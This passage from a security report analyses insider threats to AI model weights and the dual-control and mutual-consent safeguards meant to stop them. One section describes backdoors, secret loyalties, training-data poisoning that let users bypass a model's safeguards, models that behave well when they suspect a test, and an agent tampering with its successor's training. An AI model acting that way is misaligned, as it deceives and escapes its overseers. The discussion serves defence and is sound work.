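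Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial on 2 November, while Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. No court has yet decided whether Liaw and Chang, the two senior insiders, took part. The Indian Express reports that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which is not a defendant.

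Smugglers don't always need an insider. According to prosecutors quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu bought Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier and lied on the shipping documents. Officers seized millions of dollars' worth of the chips. One advantage of protecting hardware is that officers can take it back from smugglers, although nobody can undo the computing it did while it was missing.

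### Misuse of weights

An insider can take usable weights alone if the file is unencrypted and their account can read it. If the file is encrypted, a technician at the cloud operator also needs the key, which an employee of the developer may be able to supply. Under dual control, the accomplice might be the second approver or an administrator who deletes the record of the transfer.

Nobody can reliably undo the copying of a model's weights, even with a court order to delete the file. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. The danger may last longer, because a model that can help with a cyberattack today will still be able to do so in five years, at least against targets that have not improved their defences.

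Some insiders can do harm without copying anything. A researcher or evaluator with permission to use a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety restrictions, can send it forbidden requests without help. An accomplice could extend the access beyond its agreed end date or switch off the monitoring. The developer can revoke a login in minutes, but the insider keeps any answers the model has already given.

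In April 2026, Bloomberg reported unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected partners because it considered the model dangerous. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the report, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access on the day the model was announced, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the contractor's credentials and information from a data leak at another company, Mercor. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and did not attempt cyberattacks.

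The evidence for this case is weaker than a court record but stronger than rumour. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment. The account describes use of the model but mentions no copying of its weights. It involves one insider and several outsiders, so it does not meet this report's definition of collusion. Limiting the release to trusted partners offered little protection, because one contractor's login gave a group of friends access to the model.

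Covert alteration changes what the model does but leaves the weights in place. Banerjee and Aarne call it sabotage when the attacker makes the model worse at its work, and subversion when the attacker makes it serve the attacker's interests. The mildest subversion they describe is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only when a certain phrase or setting triggers it. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for one government's offices.

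The most serious form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to help that person or group across many kinds of work, without waiting for a trigger, and would behave well when it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne think attackers could use much the same methods to create a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. They judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on someone's behalf but might soon be able to.

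Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding misleading examples to a model's training data, and they may not need inside access to do it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). This is worrying because the number of documents needed barely changed with model size, and 250 documents are harder to find in a larger training set. But the largest model tested was small by frontier standards, and a simple backdoor is much simpler than a secret loyalty.

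Insiders are better placed than outsiders to tamper with post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model how to behave. Most of the data for it is private, so an outsider usually can't alter it. An employee can also study the developer's filters and choose poisoned examples that will pass them. An obvious accomplice would be the person who approves the data, but an honest approver might also let the examples through. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study Banerjee and Aarne describe, researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which behaviour it would produce, and the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. A human approver who missed them too would have been deceived, as Ben is by Ana.

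Direct changes to the weights are easier to catch. Adding random noise to them makes the model measurably worse than its saved checkpoints. An insider could instead train an altered model elsewhere and swap it for the approved one. To detect such swaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signatures and checksums for checkpoints. Checksums work like the hashes described earlier. If one person can replace the file and another maintains the list of approved hashes, the two can defeat the check together. Hashes also cannot reveal poisoned training data, because the developer computes the hash after training on that data has changed the model.

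AI agents could also take part in this kind of misuse. Developers already use models to write code and hope to automate much of their research. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an agent with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. The agent would need no human accomplice if the developer let it both prepare and approve the training data.

A developer that discovers tampering in a model can withdraw it and restore an older version, if it knows when the tampering began. If it doesn't, every checkpoint and every model trained on the same data becomes suspect. The model's past work is harder to repair. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent that writes software for banks and government agencies for nine months before anyone notices. Its owners could switch it off in a day, but would have to search for hidden flaws in everything it had written.

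Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders, including executives who can override security controls, as moderately likely. These rankings are informed judgements, because there are too few known cases to measure a rate. Banerjee and Aarne also say that courts have not tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access they were entitled to use.

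### What the public record lacks

No publicly known case proves that colluding insiders stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025, and the insider cases that became public in 2026 concern other things.

| Case | What insiders took or misused | Status | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Google's AI data-centre designs | Theft proven, under appeal; espionage counts thrown out | One |
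| Ghandali and others | Mobile-chip secrets from several companies | Alleged, February 2026 | Three insiders |
| Diverted AI servers | Servers with restricted chips | Broker pleaded guilty; two company insiders not convicted | Two alleged insiders, with brokers and a buyer |
| Claude Mythos | Use of a restricted model | Reported in the press; Anthropic said it was investigating | One insider and several outsiders |

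A company that reports no theft may have had none, may have failed to notice one, or may have chosen not to disclose it. An unnoticed theft is more plausible for weights than for money or chips, because copying weights leaves the original file in place. Deliberate silence is also plausible, because disclosure can alarm customers and investors, or warn suspects during an investigation.

The lack of public reports of insider theft is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose there was a 10% chance that insiders stole a particular developer's weights last year. If there was a 20% chance that the public would have heard of such a theft, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 8%. If that chance was 90%, the estimate falls to about 1%. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

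A lack of public cases from recent years is even less informative, because charges can come long after the conduct. Prosecutors first indicted Ding 22 months after his uploads began, and announced the Ghandali charges two and a half years after Google revoked Samaneh Ghandali's access. McConnell notes that in both cases Google spotted suspicious activity and reported it to the authorities. If a developer had weaker monitoring or was less willing to involve the police, similar conduct might never become public. Insiders who plan carefully are also less likely to appear in court records than those who leave traces.

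The lack of public reports is better evidence that no one has posted a leading developer's newest model online than that no one has secretly stolen one. Many users would have noticed a model posted online, and the earlier leaks that RAND counted did reach the press. But a foreign intelligence service that ran a stolen model only on its own machines could keep the theft secret for years.

Few cases of collusion have been proven, but that is also weak evidence that AI insiders are unwilling to collude. Ding could copy what he wanted with his own account, so he didn't need a partner who might report him or expect a share of the proceeds. The sale of restricted servers required internal approval and had to pass audits, and prosecutors allege that company insiders, brokers and a buyer worked together in that case.

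## Dual control: two people for one action

If Google had put its designs under dual control, Ding would have needed an accomplice or had to fool a colleague. How much such a rule helps depends on what the second person does, and people use "two-person rule" for several different arrangements.

### Four kinds of two-person rule

| Rule | What it requires | Applied to the developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
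| Separation of duties | Different people do different steps | One engineer prepares an export and another runs it |
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve the same step | Two administrators both approve the export |
| Two-person integrity | Nobody is ever alone with the asset | Two technicians enter the server room together |
| Split knowledge | Nobody ever knows the whole secret | Two administrators each hold part of the key to the weights |

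Separation of duties is an old bookkeeping practice that Clark and Wilson made central to commercial computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example of a company buying supplies, one employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who did all four steps could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived. When different people do each step, such a payment would not match the other records unless those people conspired.

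Clark and Wilson acknowledged that collusion defeats the method, and noted that auditors routinely certify systems on the assumption that nobody is colluding. They still thought the method had worked very well against fraud, and suggested choosing the people at random so that conspirators couldn't count on working together. Their optimism applies only partly to model weights, because copying a file creates no mismatch in the records.

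Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle behind dual authorisation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. However, a single lie can still open the lock if both keyholders believe it.

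The US government's glossary for national security systems defines two-person integrity as requiring the presence of at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. The detection requirement is demanding. For example, a guard who watches a technician plug a device into a server adds little protection if the guard can't tell a diagnostic tool from a copying tool.

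Split knowledge protects a secret by dividing it between people, but giving each person part of the secret makes the rest easier to guess. Suppose a safe has an eight-digit combination, and Ana and Ben get four digits each. A stranger would have to try up to 100 million combinations, but Ana would have to try only 10,000. A better method gives Ana eight random digits and gives Ben the digits that produce the combination when added to Ana's one by one, ignoring any carried tens. If the combination starts with 4 and Ana's first digit is 9, Ben's is 5, because 9 + 5 ends in 4. Neither set of digits on its own reveals anything about the combination.

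Engineers can divide a cryptographic key the same way, using binary digits, and threshold schemes extend the idea to larger groups. But if Ana's laptop joins the two parts, Ana can keep the whole key. A hardware security module should therefore join them instead, because it can use the key without revealing it.

A developer can have one of these rules and lack the others. Dual authorisation for exports won't stop a lone technician from pulling a disk out of a server, and an administrator who connects from home can bypass two-person integrity in the server room.

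### An export request, step by step

Suppose Dana, an engineer at the developer, needs to copy the 1-terabyte model to a backup site, and Ana and Ben are the approvers. A well-designed system would handle her request like this:

1. *Request.* Dana names the exact file by its hash and gives the destination, the reason and a time limit. This prevents open-ended permission. If she could ask for general access to the weights, Ana and Ben would be approving whatever she later chose to do.
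2. *Display.* The system shows the approvers the file, its size, who will hold the key at the other end, and how much data has already gone there this month. It generates this description from the command that it will run, so Dana can't get approval with a misleading summary. The running total exposes an attempt to split one large export into many small ones.
3. *Approval.* Ana and Ben read the description on separate devices, and each signs the exact command with a private key. One hacked laptop can't supply both approvals, and nobody can change the destination after they sign.
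4. *Enforcement.* A system that neither Ana nor Ben administers checks both signatures. It then releases the file once, encrypted for the approved destination. An approver who administered this system could simply remove the check.
5. *Log.* The system records the request, the description, both signatures and the result in a place where Dana, Ana and Ben can't edit them. This prevents them from erasing the evidence, and an investigator can later see what the approvers saw.

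Ana and Ben can still steal the model if they collude, but a log will record both their names. In the earlier example, each stood to gain $1 million and dreaded the punishment as much as losing $3 million, so the theft stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. The log could raise the chance that far if someone has a reason to check it.

The procedure also has to cover every route to the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" requires the system to check every access to every object. If the nightly backup program can read the unencrypted weights, whoever controls that program can take them without Ana or Ben. Once the approved copy reaches the backup site, the administrators there need the same restrictions, or a thief will go to them instead.

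### What current standards ask for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from which organisations select safeguards, lists dual authorisation as AC-3(2). The control requires two authorised people to approve certain commands or actions, but the organisation decides which ones. A developer could therefore apply AC-3(2) to its payroll system, leave out weight exports and still say that it uses the control. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

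Many sensitive systems don't have to use dual authorisation, AC-3(2). NIST recommends its High baseline for systems whose failure could be severe or catastrophic. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 controls for that baseline, and AC-3(2) isn't among them. In myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, a similar list for the US Department of Defense, dual authorisation appears only at Impact Level 6, the level for cloud systems that hold secret information. A comparison table by the Secure Controls Framework shows that NIST's separate set of enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, includes dual authorisation for critical or sensitive operations.

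The most detailed public proposal for AI developers is much stricter. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would need to reach the top of RAND's five-level scale. The measures are meant to protect against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft for a non-profit task force and thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. The draft is version 0.1, and no developer has to follow it.

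The draft applies AC-3(2) especially to the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. It sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. Any operation on the weights that needs dual authorisation must involve at least one custodian from the top level. The draft also calls for technical enforcement through split knowledge or an approval system, not just a written policy.

Custodians would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Investigators would interview them and their references, and repeat the screening every 13 months. Custodians would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The second approver could come from a lower level and have had less vetting. That may not matter much if the second approver is from another team and has no ties to the custodian, but the control doesn't require that.

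The draft has a separate rule for the most protected rooms, which it calls Red Zones. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone who isn't a top-level custodian needs a continuous escort, including vendors and staff one level down. The two-person rule would also have to cover shipments, because a limit on outgoing data would force large exports onto encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues say that dual authorisation matters more because private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for the threat they describe. *AI Security Priorities* gives reason to doubt it by reporting that foreign operatives have obtained remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. An operative with two such jobs could approve his own request from two accounts. Meeting both approvers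 in person would prevent this cheaply.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a less demanding standard that developers could meet sooner. It contains 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which a developer would introduce over six to twelve months. RAND adapted the controls from the NIST catalogue to address 31 attack methods that it rates as highly feasible. Dual authorisation is only one option in that catalogue, so a standard based on it doesn't necessarily require two people to approve an export.

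Other guidance addresses the same problem without requiring a second approver. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for protecting model weights during deployment, covering encryption, secure servers and access by role. None mentions a second person. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those insiders use, against copying and "unilateral modification". Dual authorisation is one way to do that. Nevo also suggests limiting the rate of data transfer and restricting interfaces to approved kinds of request.

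### What developers claim

Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it uses more than 100 security controls, including "two-party authorization for model weight access". The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy, separate from RAND's scale. In the accompanying report of May 2025, Anthropic also listed two-party authorization and said that its first implementation of the ASL-3 measures would almost certainly be imperfect.

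A two-person rule for "access" may be weaker than the export procedure above. If two people approve a login and the engineer can then run any command, the second person hasn't approved any particular command. Anthropic's short description doesn't make clear whether its rule covers each action or only access.

In version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats its standard was meant to stop. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard still covered threats from ordinary employees. A two-person rule could obstruct an insider working for a foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic didn't promise that its protections would hold against one. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the current commitment may differ.

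Critics have disputed whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the policy counted corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered. Part of the dispute concerned staff at the companies that host Anthropic's weights, who can reach the machines but aren't permitted to read the model. Requiring two approvals inside Anthropic wouldn't stop them from reading it unless encryption or protected hardware made those approvals necessary for access. The post relies on public documents, so it can't show whether the controls work.

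Other companies offer less to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only RAND's second security level for some dangerous models, which wouldn't protect them against insiders. He also criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models that could assist biological or chemical terrorism. He read 2025 versions of their policies, and a company may have controls it doesn't publish.

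Researchers sometimes treat two-person rules as normal practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical leading developer and assumes it requires several people for access to its most sensitive assets. The description draws on research papers and on developers' reports, blog posts and talks. It is a reasonable starting point for analysis, but it doesn't independently confirm what the developers say.

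To test the two-person rule, a developer could give outside testers one approver's credentials and ask them to export a harmless file that the system treats as model weights. If they succeeded, the rule would have failed. Publishing the result would give better evidence of whether the rule works than listing more controls. Nevo recommends a similar test as part of quarterly government exercises, in which testers would use insider credentials to imitate rogue employees.

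### Approvals without reading

The second approver only helps if he reads the request. If Ben reviews forty requests a day at five minutes each, he will need more than three hours, so he will probably start skimming. Sharing the approval with a colleague can make this worse, because each may assume that the other has checked.

Suppose a false request gets through only if no approver reads it. One approver who reads half of all requests misses 50% of the false ones. Two who each read half, independently, miss 25%. But if each starts relying on the other and reads only a fifth, they miss 64%, which is worse than the single approver. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should measure how carefully approvers read requests as well as counting signatures.

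According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's monitoring of its AI systems filters activity automatically and passes about thirty summaries a week to human reviewers. Approving exports is a different task, but this workload is closer to what a person could handle carefully. Reviewers never see what the filter drops, however, so for weight exports it is safer to make requests rare than to have software choose which ones people review.

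### Switching the rule off

Whoever maintains the approval system may be able to disable it. Suppose three administrators can each turn off the two-person rule alone, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one is corrupt is about 3%, roughly 300 times the 0.01% chance that two named approvers are both corrupt, so nearly all of the risk in this example comes from the administrators.

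The developer can require two people for any change to the two-person rule, the list of approvers or the software that checks signatures. If changes also take effect only after 24 hours and everyone on the security team is notified, the team has a day to catch a change made by a corrupt administrator. Similar safeguards should cover the creation of approver accounts, because an administrator who can create one alone can use it to supply the second signature himself.

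Emergencies make a strict two-person rule harder to keep. If the model starts helping an attacker while Ben is asleep, Ana should be able to shut it down without waiting for him. But if declaring an emergency also let her export the weights alone, a thief in her position could declare or cause one to steal them.

A sensible rule would let one person stop things but require two to release them. Ana alone could cut a network connection, suspend an account or shut down the model. Those actions can be disruptive, but the developer can usually reverse them, whereas it can't recall a copy of the weights. If customers lose service, staff could use an emergency account that can restart the approved model but not copy it. The account should expire within hours and alert other people as soon as anyone uses it.

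Reserve approvers also reduce the need for exceptions. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering within an hour and a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

| People who may approve | Chance that two answer within an hour | Chance that two or more are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Four | 99.6% | 0.06% |
| Ten | Over 99.99% | 0.4% |

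Having four approvers instead of two removes nearly all of the waiting, and the risk is still much lower than the 8.9% for any two of fifty. Waiting falls by less if all four live in the same city and sleep at the same time. Putting them in different time zones would help, and would also make it harder to threaten two of them at once.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange that required several people to approve large transfers. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Every required approver had approved the transfer, and investigators didn't report any collusion among them.

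Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed three signatures. The signers viewed and approved transactions on a web page run by Safe, a wallet software supplier. According to the investigators, the attackers first compromised a Safe developer's computer. On 19 February they changed the code that Safe's website sent to its users. The altered code became active only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which the attackers may have used for testing, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice.

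Two days later, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The page showed that transfer, but the altered code had replaced the transaction they were about to sign. The signers, who included Bybit's chief executive, approved it with their separate signing devices. Those devices kept the keys safe but didn't display in readable terms what the transaction would do. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, and the attackers then emptied the wallet of about 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency. Within minutes they put the normal code back on Safe's website. The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found no sign that anyone had broken into the exchange's own systems.

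Using separate people, keys and computers didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same page for their description of the transaction. Additional signers would have seen the same false description. Honest signers still approved the transaction, and because their signatures were genuine, a log that recorded only signatures would have shown it as properly approved.

The same thing could happen with a weight export. Ana and Ben might see the address of the backup site while signing a command that sends the weights to a thief's server. The second step of the procedure prevents this only if the software that displays the command describes it accurately. A safer design would give Ben a second display, running software from a different team or supplier, that decodes the signed command independently. The export would stop if the two descriptions differed.

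Thiergart and colleagues apply this reasoning to network equipment. They require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. They don't extend the requirement to the screens that approvers read. NIST warns that mixing technologies adds complexity and can lead to mistakes, but a second display still seems worthwhile for weight exports, which are rare and irreversible.

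If one AI model summarises every request for both approvers, an attacker who misleads that model can mislead both people at once. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write inputs specifically to deceive models that review code. They treat a compromised or misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leave specific protections against it to later versions. Until those protections exist, at least one approver should read the command without an AI summary.

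Bybit knew within hours that its money was gone and borrowed enough to keep paying customers, but a developer that approved a false export might not notice anything wrong. The developer should therefore confirm after every export that the file reached the intended site, and investigate immediately if that site has no record of it.

### Cost and delay

For weight exports, the approvers' time costs little compared with the expected loss it could prevent. If a developer makes ten exports a week and two approvers each spend ten minutes on every export, their time comes to about 173 hours a year, or $35,000 at $200 an hour. *AI Security Priorities* says that a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars. If a theft would cost $1 billion and a second approver cut its annual probability from 1% to 0.11%, the expected loss would fall by $8.9 million a year. The 0.11% includes the chance that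 a shared cause corrupts both approvers. These probabilities are invented, but the reduction would have to be about 250 times smaller before the approvers' time cost more than it saved.

Delay can cost far more than the approvers' time. If a training run on 10,000 chips waits four hours for a second person to approve a restart, the developer loses $80,000 at $2 per chip-hour. One such delay a week would cost about $4.2 million a year, nearly half the benefit in the example. Restarting from an approved checkpoint sends no copy out of the cluster, so one person could safely do it if the system first checks the file's hash. Two people should still approve any change to the list of approved checkpoints.

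Physical presence is more expensive. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. Under the SL5 draft, those people would also need the most thorough vetting. Few companies would accept this for every server room, which is a reason to keep the weights in as few places as possible.

The restrictions could burden researchers even more. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results immediately, on any system with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Code must pass testing and be signed before it runs there. This makes approval more meaningful, because the approvers know which program will run, but it would slow anyone who wants to try an idea and adjust it. The draft allows faster experiments on systems without that access.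 That may suit most researchers, since they can usually work through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND describes.

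## Mutual consent: separate parties that can each refuse

Dual control can't stop a chief executive who employs both approvers, but under mutual consent a separate organisation or state can refuse. The United States and its allies tried this with nuclear missiles around 1960 and soon found that a right to refuse has little effect without the means to enforce it.

### Dual-key missiles and coded locks

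In 1958 the United States began stationing Thor nuclear missiles in Britain, and later stationed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. British crews ran the Thors, but US law kept the warheads in American custody. Launching a Thor took two keys, one held by a Royal Air Force officer and the other by an American officer, and the two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch.

An American missile crew also used two keys, but both officers answered to the same commander. With the Thors, one officer answered to the British government and the other to the American government, so neither government could fire a missile just by giving orders to its own people.

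It was less clear that American custodians could keep control of the weapons. Late in 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and came home worried. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, later recalled aircraft with German markings, loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American with a rifle. The guard had the right to refuse to release the bombs, but he couldn't have stopped the host country's forces if they were determined to take them.

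The remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. Sastry and colleagues cite them as a precedent for controlling AI training and describe them as requiring several authorised people. For the weapons in allied hands, it mattered more that the code was kept elsewhere, because a host that overpowered the guard would still lack it.

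The locks strengthened only the Americans' ability to refuse. The allies could refuse because they supplied the crews, the aircraft and the missile sites. Each side controlled something the other needed and couldn't easily replace, which is a good test of whether a party can really refuse.

In the three-party example, the developer can withhold the key to its encrypted weights, and the cloud operator can switch off its machines. The public institute has only a contract, so if the developer runs a new version without the institute's approval, the institute can only complain afterwards. To have the same power as the others, it would need the machines to check for its signature before they start.

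It is harder to give two parties opposed interests than to give them separate employers. The developer and the operator both earn money when the model runs, so the operator has little reason to refuse an extra job. Companies can also hide a bribe more easily than two administrators can. An administrator might have to explain a sudden $50,000, but the developer can reward the operator with a bigger contract next year, which looks like ordinary business.

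### Simmons on parties that distrust each other

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied what two parties can safely do together when each expects the other to cheat. One problem he worked on came from plans to verify a nuclear test ban with seismic sensors on the other country's soil. The monitoring country had to know that the host hadn't altered the readings, while the host had to know that the sensor was sending nothing else.

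The host could not have read encrypted messages. The sensor could instead send its readings unencrypted, with an attached code that would expose any alteration. But in 1983 Simmons showed that some authentication codes and signatures can carry hidden messages through what he called a subliminal channel. For the same reason, each party sharing AI hardware has to inspect the mechanism that checks signatures as well as the jobs it approves.

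Simmons also worked on actions that need the consent of two national teams. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each post three officers at a site, and any four of the six can act. The three Americans then need to bribe only one Soviet officer. What Simmons called a compartmented scheme sets a separate requirement for each team. If it required two officers from each, the Americans would have to bribe two Soviet officers.

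### The arithmetic of refusal

In a t-of-n scheme, an action needs at least t of the n parties, so misuse takes t colluders. Blocking an action takes n − t + 1 refusals, because that leaves only t − 1 willing parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as n − t, which is one too few. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, two refusals still leave three parties, which is enough to act.

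The two numbers always add up to n + 1. For a fixed number of parties, a rule that requires one more colluder for misuse therefore lets one fewer refusal block a request. The table assumes that each of five parties, independently of the others, has an illustrative 5% chance of being willing to join a misuse and a 10% chance of refusing or not answering a legitimate request.

| Rule | Colluders needed for misuse | Chance that enough are willing | Refusals needed to block | Chance of blocking a legitimate request |
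|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring approval from four of five parties instead of three makes misuse about 39 times less likely and an unwanted block nearly ten times more likely. The stricter rule makes sense for releasing weights, which can't be undone, but not for restarting a stalled job.

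As with the two administrators, a shared cause would matter more than the smallest figures in the table. A 0.1% chance that one government successfully pressures all five parties is more than thirty times the 4-of-5 figure.

### Sharing a secret

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to build a t-of-n scheme. Suppose three parties want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 7. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17.

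The dealer gives each party one point on the line. Party 1 gets (1, 10), Party 2 gets (2, 13) and Party 3 gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line:

- Parties 1 and 2 see a rise of 3 in one step, so they go back one step from 10 and get 7.
- Parties 2 and 3 see the same rise, go back two steps from 13 and get 7.
- Parties 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 in two steps, or 3 a step, and go back from 10 to 7.

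Party 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at the first step, which reveals nothing about the secret. The line could start at a secret of 0 and rise by 10, or start at 12 and rise by 15, since 12 + 15 = 27 and 27 − 17 = 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, and the dealer chose the rise at random, so all 17 remain equally likely.

To require three parties, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. To require t parties, the dealer uses a polynomial with t − 1 random coefficients. For a real 256-bit key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime larger than any possible key.

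The basic method assumes honest participants. If Party 2 announces 14 instead of 13, Party 1 computes a rise of 4 and gets the wrong secret, 6. But Party 2 has heard Party 1's true share and can work out the real secret alone. Later versions prevent this by publishing data that lets everyone check a share without learning it.

The dealer is a bigger problem, because whoever draws the line knows the secret. In 1990, Simmons and Ingemar Ingemarsson described a way to set up a shared secret without a trusted dealer. In a common method today, each party draws its own random line and gives every party one point on it. Each party then adds up the heights of the points it receives. These sums lie on a new line, whose starting height is the secret. It equals the sum of the original lines' starting heights, and nobody knows it.

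### Signing without rebuilding the key

Whoever controls the machine that joins the shares can keep the whole key and use it without asking for consent again, as in the earlier example of Ana's laptop. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) makes a similar point about cryptocurrency, where a single master key is a single point of compromise.

A threshold signature avoids the problem, because the parties sign with their shares and never join them. For Parties 1 and 2, recovering the secret amounts to doubling Party 1's share and subtracting Party 2's, since 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. The same recipe works on signatures. Suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the secret, modulo 17, and that the message is the number 5:

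1. With the whole secret, the signature would be 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 1.
2. Party 1 multiplies 5 by its share of 10 and gets 50, which leaves 16.
3. Party 2 multiplies 5 by its share of 13 and gets 65, which leaves 14.
4. Doubling 16 and subtracting 14 gives 18, which leaves 1.

The result is the correct signature, although nobody has rebuilt the 7. This toy version is insecure because anyone can divide the signature by 5 to recover the secret. Real schemes use mathematical operations that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time on today's computers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Digital Signatures* (Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz, 2023) warns that quantum computers could reverse some of these operations, and reviews threshold versions of newer signatures meant to withstand quantum attacks. It also reports that NIST has called for submissions of threshold schemes.

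A simpler alternative is to give each party its own complete key and have a machine count the valid signatures before it acts. This suits a handful of organisations better. A threshold signature usually doesn't show which parties took part, but separate signatures do, so an investigator can see who approved a forbidden job.

Both methods control what a machine will accept. Neither protects weights that the parties have already decrypted on an ordinary server.

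### Chips that wait for several signatures

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early version of mutual consent for AI, which it calls "shareable execution control". The simplest example is a computer that needs passwords from several users before it runs a program. In another, two institutes each give the other some control over how they use their own technology.

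Sastry and colleagues apply the idea to large training runs. They suggest modifying chips to start a job only after all the required parties, which might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, have signed it. They call the proposal speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the same mechanism as "akin to distributing a veto". He says it could also discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip would be useless for a large run without the signatures.

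The most detailed design comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that sees everything going in and out. In the three-party example, a training run might work like this:

1. The developer submits the program's hash, the hash of the training data, the number of chips and a limit on the total computation.
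2. The institute and the cloud operator review the request and sign it, as the developer does.
3. The small processor checks the signatures against public keys that the manufacturer installed when it assembled the device.
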